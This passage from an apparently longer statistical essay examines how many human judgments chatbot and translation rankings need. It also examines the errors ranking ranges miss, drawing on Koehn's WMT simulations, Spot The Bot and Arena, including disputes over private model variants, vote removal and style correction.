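An evaluator who wants 80% power for every pair has to multiply by the number of pairs:

| Systems | Pairs | Total for a win rate of 0.60 | For 0.55 | For 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 2,900 | 11,700 | 74,000 |
| 15 | 105 | 20,400 | 82,000 | 515,000 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 238,000 | 959,000 | 6.0 million |

Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of judgments needed. Detecting a win rate of 0.60 takes 194 decisive judgments per pair without correction, about 350 with a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs, and about 600 with a correction for 1,225 pairs. Power of 80% for each pair is also much weaker than 80% for the whole table. If 15 real differences each have an 80% chance of being significant, the chance that all of them are is only about 3.5%.

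A ranking can need far fewer judgments than a full set of pairwise tests, because each system's score uses its results against all opponents. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) defines power as the probability of recovering the ranking and estimates it by simulation. For 24 systems, 80 participants making 30 comparisons each were enough for 90% power. That is 2,400 judgments for 276 pairs, or fewer than nine per pair on average. This number also depends on how far apart the simulated systems are, so it does not apply to a group of systems that are close in quality.

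Koehn used simulation to estimate how many judgments a translation contest needs. For 15 systems, the table of recommendations gives these minimums for separating a given share of the pairs with a sign test at the 5% level:

| Share of pairs separated | Judgments | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,000 | 114 |
| 70% | 40,000 | 381 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 762 |
| 90% | 350,000 | 3,333 |

Separating 90% of the pairs takes more than four times as many total judgments as separating 80%, because the last pairs to separate are the most closely matched. The simulation has no ties, so these totals count only decisive judgments.

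Koehn's text and table give different figures. According to the text, the 13,000 judgments in the 2012 French-to-English contest separated about 70% of the pairs, and 40,000 would separate 80%. In the table, the figures are only slightly more than half for 13,000 judgments and 70% for 40,000.

The table is probably right, because it agrees with Koehn's other simulation results. With 10,000 judgments, ranges built from pairwise tests covered 8.1 ranks on average, so the tests left about 7 of a system's 14 opponents undecided and separated about half the pairs. With 40,000 judgments, the ranges covered 4.9 ranks on average, so the tests left about 4 opponents undecided and separated about 72% of the pairs.

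Koehn describes the simulation behind these figures as using a variance of 10, but the figures fit a standard deviation of 10. With a variance of 10, translation quality would vary much less, and 12,000 judgments should separate about 80% of the pairs.

Koehn concluded that the contests needed two to three times the 10,000 to 20,000 judgments they had collected per task. With 30,000 judgments, bootstrap ranges would split 15 systems into about four clusters, and each system's range would cover about three ranks.

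### The Spot The Bot stability experiment

Deriu and colleagues used the data they already had to estimate how many conversations they needed. For each sample size from 3 to 45, they drew that many conversations at random for each pair of bots and computed the ranking, repeating this 1,000 times. They looked for the smallest sample size at which the same ranking appeared in at least 95% of the repetitions.

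Separating the systems took 33 conversations per pair in Dailydialog and more than 40 in the other two domains. In PersonaChat, the instability came mainly from two bots that were close to each other, Lost in Conversation and KVMemNN. When either one was removed, 25 conversations were enough, but removing any other bot left the requirement at 40 or more. Deriu and colleagues conclude that the number depends on the pool of bots and that evaluators should determine it empirically.

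How much these numbers mean depends on whether the team drew conversations with replacement, which the paper doesn't specify. It says only that they "randomly sample" conversations, and it calls the procedure subsampling, which usually implies drawing without replacement.

If conversations are drawn without replacement, a sample of 45 contains all of them, so all 1,000 repetitions would use identical data and agree, apart from any randomness in the ranking procedure. Slightly smaller samples would nearly have to agree as well, since any two samples of 40 share at least 35 conversations. A requirement of "over 40" might therefore reflect only the size of the dataset. With 100 conversations per pair, the same experiment might have given a higher number.

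The variance of a win rate in samples of m conversations, drawn without replacement from 45, is proportional to 1/m − 1/45. For m new conversations, it would be proportional to 1/m. The standard deviation for samples of 33 is therefore about half what it would be for 33 new conversations, and for samples of 40 it is a third. Samples of 22 or 23 vary about as much as a new set of 45 would. If the team drew without replacement, agreement at 22 or 23 conversations is the best guide to whether a repeat of the study would give the same ranking, and none of the three full pools had reached 95% agreement at that size.

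Drawing with replacement would avoid the forced agreement. With or without replacement, the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. If small samples always left every bot in one cluster, that ranking would count as perfectly stable, even if the bots differed in quality.

Judged by the stability results, the paper's time estimate is also too low. Deriu and colleagues calculate that 40 judgments at 24 seconds each take 16 minutes per pair, or less than three hours for five bots. But the experiment counted conversations, each with up to six judgments. Forty conversations with six judgments each would take 96 minutes per pair, or 16 hours for all ten pairs. At Dailydialog's tie rates, only about 10 of 40 judgments would be decisive, and a bot would have to win 9 of those 10 for a significant result.

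### Spending judgments where they help most

If one chatbot beats another in 95 of 100 decisive judgments, another hundred are very unlikely to change the conclusion that judges prefer it. Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to decide which pair to show next, so judges spend more time on close or uncertain pairs.

Sakaguchi and colleagues did this for translation systems with TrueSkill's scores:

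1. Pick a system, for example the one with the highest variance.
2. Give every possible opponent the weight e^(−|μ₁ − μ₂|), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two systems' current scores.
3. Draw an opponent at random in proportion to the weights, and ask a judge to compare the two.

An opponent with the same score has a weight of 1, and one whose score differs by 1 has a weight of 0.37. In a test on the 2013 French-to-English data, the first fifth of the selected pairs was spread almost evenly over all combinations of systems. By the last fifth, most pairs were between systems with neighbouring ranks.

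With 25,000 judgments, the method produced clusters that Sakaguchi and colleagues considered well-sized, while WMT had used about 80,000 for its eight official clusters. Some of the reduction may come from TrueSkill's scoring rather than from the choice of pairs, since WMT used the mean win rate. The systems were in the same order after 1,000 judgments as after 25,000, so most of the extra judgments helped show which differences were real.

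The rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed for Arena instead asks how much one more vote would shrink a pair's confidence interval. If a pair has n votes and its estimate has a spread of s, the probability of showing it next is proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

For equal values of s, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as one with 400.

The team tested the rule in a simulation based on scores fitted to 213,576 real votes:

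| Goal | Random pairs | Adaptive pairs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate matrix to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry scores to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes | 5% |

The saving is much smaller for the scores, probably because each score already combines information from many pairs. Arena ranks models by score, so the 5% figure is more relevant.

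Arena's current sampling policy has aims besides statistical efficiency. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. In a reply to critics, Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site better for visitors. It reweights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling.

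The number of judgments can be reduced further if the goal is a single order. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* uses a sorting algorithm to choose the pairs. Merge sort, for instance, can order 46 models with at most 213 pairings instead of all 1,035. The method collects judgments on each chosen pair until the evidence favours one model, and it allows a higher risk of error for pairs that would need many judgments to resolve. On three collections of recorded judgments, it used about 7% to 22% of the data. An older adaptive method needed 52% to 73% and produced worse rankings.

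Using fewer votes made the ranking slightly less accurate. For 46 Arena models, the best version of the method used 9.7% of the votes, and its order agreed with 61.0% of the recorded preferences. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to all the votes agreed with 62.6%, and a random order would agree with 50%. The method also gives no ranking ranges, so a reader can't tell which neighbouring models it barely separated.

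It also uses a language model to select prompts that are likely to reveal a preference. The selected prompts helped only a little, requiring fewer judgments than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials. Lee's mathematical results suggest a reason. If the difference between two models is about equally visible on all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing judgments among them can help much.

### When to stop

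Some differences are too small to be worth resolving. On 22 November 2026, Arena's top two models were 7 points apart. If that gap were exact and no votes were ties, a direct comparison would need about 19,300 votes to detect it with 80% power. Four days earlier, the first-placed model had 4,273 votes across all its opponents. Arena could collect enough votes, but the result would matter little to someone choosing between the two models, because the leader would win only about 51 of every 100 decisive votes.

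A sensible plan is to choose the smallest difference that would affect a decision, calculate how many judgments are needed to detect it, and stop collecting at that number. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant would produce too many false findings unless the test accounts for repeated looks at the data. If the budget can't cover the required number, Lee advises describing the comparison as underpowered.

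With enough judgments, an evaluator can also show that a difference is negligible. Suppose only win rates of 0.52 or more matter, and one system has a win rate of 0.505 over 4,900 decisive judgments. The 95% interval runs from 0.491 to 0.519, which rules out a win rate of 0.52 or more for either system. The evaluator can then leave the two in a shared range and use the remaining budget to compare other pairs.

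## Errors that ranking ranges do not measure

Collecting more judgments narrows the ranking ranges, but a narrow range can still be wrong. A range is too narrow if the calculation treats related judgments as independent. It can also cover the wrong ranks, for example because a company published only the best of several scores. And a range that is right for one mix of prompts and voters can be wrong for another.

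### Judgments that are not independent

In Spot The Bot, the 270 possible judgments per pair came from only 45 conversations, six from each. All three segments of a conversation start at the beginning, so if a bot's first reply is absurd, all six workers see it. Six judgments against that bot are then weaker evidence than six from different conversations.

How much weaker depends on ρ, the correlation between two judgments of the same conversation. If each judgment has variance σ², the sum of m judgments from one conversation has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

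mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the judgments were independent, the variance of their sum would be only mσ². The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

With six judgments per conversation and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so 270 judgments carry as much information as 135 independent ones. The chi-square statistic must also be divided by 2. A just-significant value of 3.9 (p = 0.048) becomes 1.95 (p = 0.16), which is not significant. With the 65 decisive judgments per pair estimated earlier, 24 of the 31 win rates would be significant instead of 27. One of the three that lose significance is GPT-2's win rate of 0.67 against BERT in Dailydialog, whose χ² falls from 7.51 to 3.76.

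A factor of 2 may be too high, because the test uses only decisive judgments. If 65 decisive judgments were scattered at random over the 45 conversations, each would share its conversation with about 1.2 others on average, and the design effect would be 1.24. If they all came from about 11 conversations with six each, the design effect would be 2. The actual design effect is probably between these values, since a conversation in which one bot does visibly better should produce several decisive judgments.

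The value of ρ is also a guess. Deriu and colleagues report how often the two workers on a segment agreed. For instance, when one labeled the weak bot "bot", the other did too in 85% of cases. But workers would also agree that often if the bot were easy to recognize in every conversation, so this figure does not determine ρ.

The bootstrap can account for the dependence without an estimate of ρ. The evaluator puts one slip in the bag for each conversation, with all its judgments on it, instead of one for each judgment, and draws 45 slips for each pair of bots. If the six judgments usually agree, the win rates will vary more between resamples and the ranges will widen.

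Resampling conversations shows how the ranking might change if the same bots held new conversations, but not how it might change with a new group of workers. A worker who cares mostly about grammar, for example, may favor the same bot in many conversations. To account for this, the evaluator can resample workers, though with only the 32 listed for Empathetic Dialogues, the estimate would be rough. To generalize to both new conversations and new workers, the evaluator has to resample both.

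Arena's votes are also related to one another. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session reached 118 votes, and every vote counted towards the scores. On a similar leaderboard, users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the data (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). So a few very active voters are unlikely to dominate such a site, but even small groups of related votes make the intervals somewhat too narrow.

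Neuhof and Benjamini show how much the choice of unit can matter. They ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models' average scores were the same in every analysis. The researchers changed only what counted as one observation in the pairwise tests:

| Unit | Number of units | 95% rank ranges | What the result generalizes to |
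|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question in one wording | 570,000 | A single rank for each model | Only this set of questions and wordings |
| One subject | 57 | Overlapping, with three models that could be fourth | New subjects and their questions |
| One prompt wording | 100 | Similar to the first row | New wordings of the same questions |

The ranges for subjects are wide because models that do well in one subject often do worse in another. Having fewer subjects than wordings does not explain the width, since the ranges for wordings stayed narrow when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 wordings. A reader who wants to know which model will do best in a new subject needs the second row, even though the first looks more precise.

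### Publishing the best of several scores

Resampling cannot correct for unpublished results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

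Suppose a company tests several variants that are in fact equally good and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus some luck, so choosing the highest score means choosing the luckiest variant. If each score has a 95% interval of ±10 points, its standard error is 5.1 points, and the normal curve gives the average inflation:

| Variants tested | Inflation in standard errors | Inflation in points | Chance that the whole interval is above the true score |
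|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.9 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.9 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.2 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.5 | 72% |

When 27 variants are equally good and only the highest score is published, its interval lies above the true score about half the time, even though each variant's interval was calculated correctly. The interval accounts for random error in a single score, but not for selecting the highest of 27.

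Arena disputed the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation only drew numbers from normal distributions and that the result depended on the spread the researchers had chosen. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 11.5 in the table.

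Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the variants could differ in true strength, so choosing the one with the best score partly selects a better model. Arena considers selecting better models a benchmark's job. The published score is then mostly accurate, but a company that can make 27 attempts still has an advantage over one that makes a single attempt.

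Arena also replied that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. It does in the long run, but the interval also narrows. If the winner of 27 equally good variants receives as many new votes as it had before, the inflation halves from 10.2 to 5.1 points, while the standard error falls from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The score is then still about 1.4 standard errors too high on average. Basing the score only on votes cast after the variant is chosen would remove the inflation.

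To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. A gap of about 1.1 standard errors is indeed unremarkable for identical models, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which probably includes some real difference.

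On fairness, Arena said that a policy it published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, so the earlier policy may not have made this clear to everyone.

In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously and had not yet received enough votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every score and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw variants. A company can therefore still publish the best of several scores, although that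 score may now be marked as preliminary at first.

### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Besides showing the best models more often, Arena may give new ones extra exposure, according to the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

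Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different things. In the current version of the paper, 8.9% is the share of models whose developers released everything openly. Another 29.7% have downloadable weights, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Companies can train on the conversations they receive from battles, which could raise their models' scores. More battles alone only make a score more precise. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a version of Llama 3.1. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though its MMLU score was lower (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). Arena pointed out that an AI model judges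 ArenaHard, so the experiment does not measure the gain in human votes. Rankings on ArenaHard correlate closely with Arena's, so some gain on Arena is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Removing a few votes

A ranking can also depend heavily on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader:

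1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take two models with close scores and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that help the leader most.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every reported reversal, though the search may miss smaller sets of votes. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets move a score much more than expected results do.

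Huang and colleagues remove the few votes that most affect the ranking, so their test does not measure sampling error. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

The two ideas are still connected. If two models have N decisive votes between them, removing as many of the leader's wins as the size of its lead makes them level. A barely significant lead is 1.96 × √N votes. That is 196 out of 10,000, or 2%, but only 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. A small percentage can therefore overturn even a significant result if the dataset is large. Comparing the number of removed votes with √N gives a fairer picture of these datasets, all judged by people:

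| Dataset | Votes removed | All votes | Share | Removed / √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% | 0.18 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% | 1.59 |

The top two models in the first row were practically level, because a lead that two votes can erase is far smaller than the sampling error. A ranking range should have included first place for both. MT-Bench remains the most robust on either measure. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may be the reason. It also has only six models, and so fewer close rivals.

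Ranking ranges reduce a ranking's sensitivity to the removal of a few votes but do not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues found that, in some datasets, a model was no longer the only one ranked first after a small share of the votes was removed, even when the ranks came from bootstrap intervals. This can happen whenever the gap between two intervals is very small.

The check is most useful when some votes may be careless or dishonest, since the ranges are calculated as if every vote were genuine. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change Arena's top ranks. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out voters with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also discards conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its name. Deleting votes merely because they are surprising would make the differences between models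 look too large, because people do sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer.

### Different prompts and voters

A single rank averages over the prompts people happened to submit. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of decisive judgments on coding prompts and chatbot B wins 60% on writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding and half are about writing, each wins 50% overall. If 70% are about coding, A wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. A would move ahead although neither chatbot had changed, and with enough votes their ranking ranges would no longer overlap.

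Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let the ranking vary with the prompt. They replace each model's fixed strength in the Bradley–Terry formula with

θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + βᵢx

Here x is a feature of the prompt, β₀ᵢ is model i's strength when x is zero, and βᵢ is how much that strength changes as x increases. They extend the method of Mogstad and colleagues to get simultaneous ranking ranges at a given x.

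They applied this to five older models in about 55,000 Arena comparisons, with prompt length as the feature. The estimated order changed as prompts got longer. The ranges also widened until the data could no longer separate several of the models.

The reversals need caution because this analysis treats each model's strength as a straight-line function of prompt length. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, even if only at a length that nobody uses. A crossing is good evidence of a reversal only if one model is ahead for short prompts and the other for long ones, with no overlap between their ranges in either case. If the ranges overlap in just one case, the data support a preference only in the other.

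On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Difficult prompts were rare, so the reasoning versions did not rank higher overall. Someone with mostly difficult questions who relied on the overall ranking would have chosen the wrong version.

The mix of prompts on a public site also changes over time. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They simulated how a change in prompts affects rankings when a model leaves. Four models played 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task and then 1,000 mostly on another. When one model left after the first 1,000, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. The departed model's score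 still reflected the old tasks, and the other models' scores depended partly on their results against it. Reweighting rare pairings does not correct for this, because the missing battles would have used different prompts.

Rankings can also depend on who votes. Among Scale AI's users, 88.6% had a college degree and the median age was 31. A precise ranking from such a group may not hold for children, older people or specialists. Arena has offered separate rankings for several fields of work since November 2025, and another for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of all prompts. These rankings are more relevant to particular users, but their ranges are wider because they are based on fewer votes.

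### What a win measures

Even a representative group of voters might reward something other than what the reader cares about. In Spot The Bot, a bot won by passing for a person more convincingly than the other bot. Deriu and colleagues found that making sense generally helped a bot go unrecognized for longer, while giving specific replies mostly made no difference. In Dailydialog, BERT won a larger share of decisive judgments than GPT-2 for specificity (78% to 55%) and fluency (77% to 69%), but GPT-2 led on sensibleness (77% to 62%) and came first in the main ranking. An assistant that said it was an AI could never win under these rules, however useful its answers were.

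An Arena win means a visitor preferred the answer, and that preference depends partly on the answer's length and appearance. On Scale AI's leaderboard, a response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored richer formatting and, surprisingly, slower responses. Scale AI suggests users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

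Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's correction for style in 2024. They added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length, the term uses the relative difference between answers A and B:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The length term is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. With the style terms in the fit, the models' scores describe their strength when answers have the same style. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

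Scale AI's correction for length, formatting and loading time also changed the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth place, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Both rankings used the same votes, so neither model's uncorrected ranking range would have shown these changes.

The correction can also remove real differences in quality. A step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better, and the fit cannot separate the effect of the length on votes from the effect of the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized experiments, in which researchers could vary the length independently of the content. The results also depend on which style features are included. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. In August 2025, Arena turned style correction off by default for its search leaderboard, after noticing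 that style affected votes differently there.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens while they work, using signals such as user disapproval and repeated attempts. These measures can also be flawed. Until 30 September 2026, the steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. More data would have made the score more precise without correcting this flaw. Arena has since changed the definition to count every turn it can judge.
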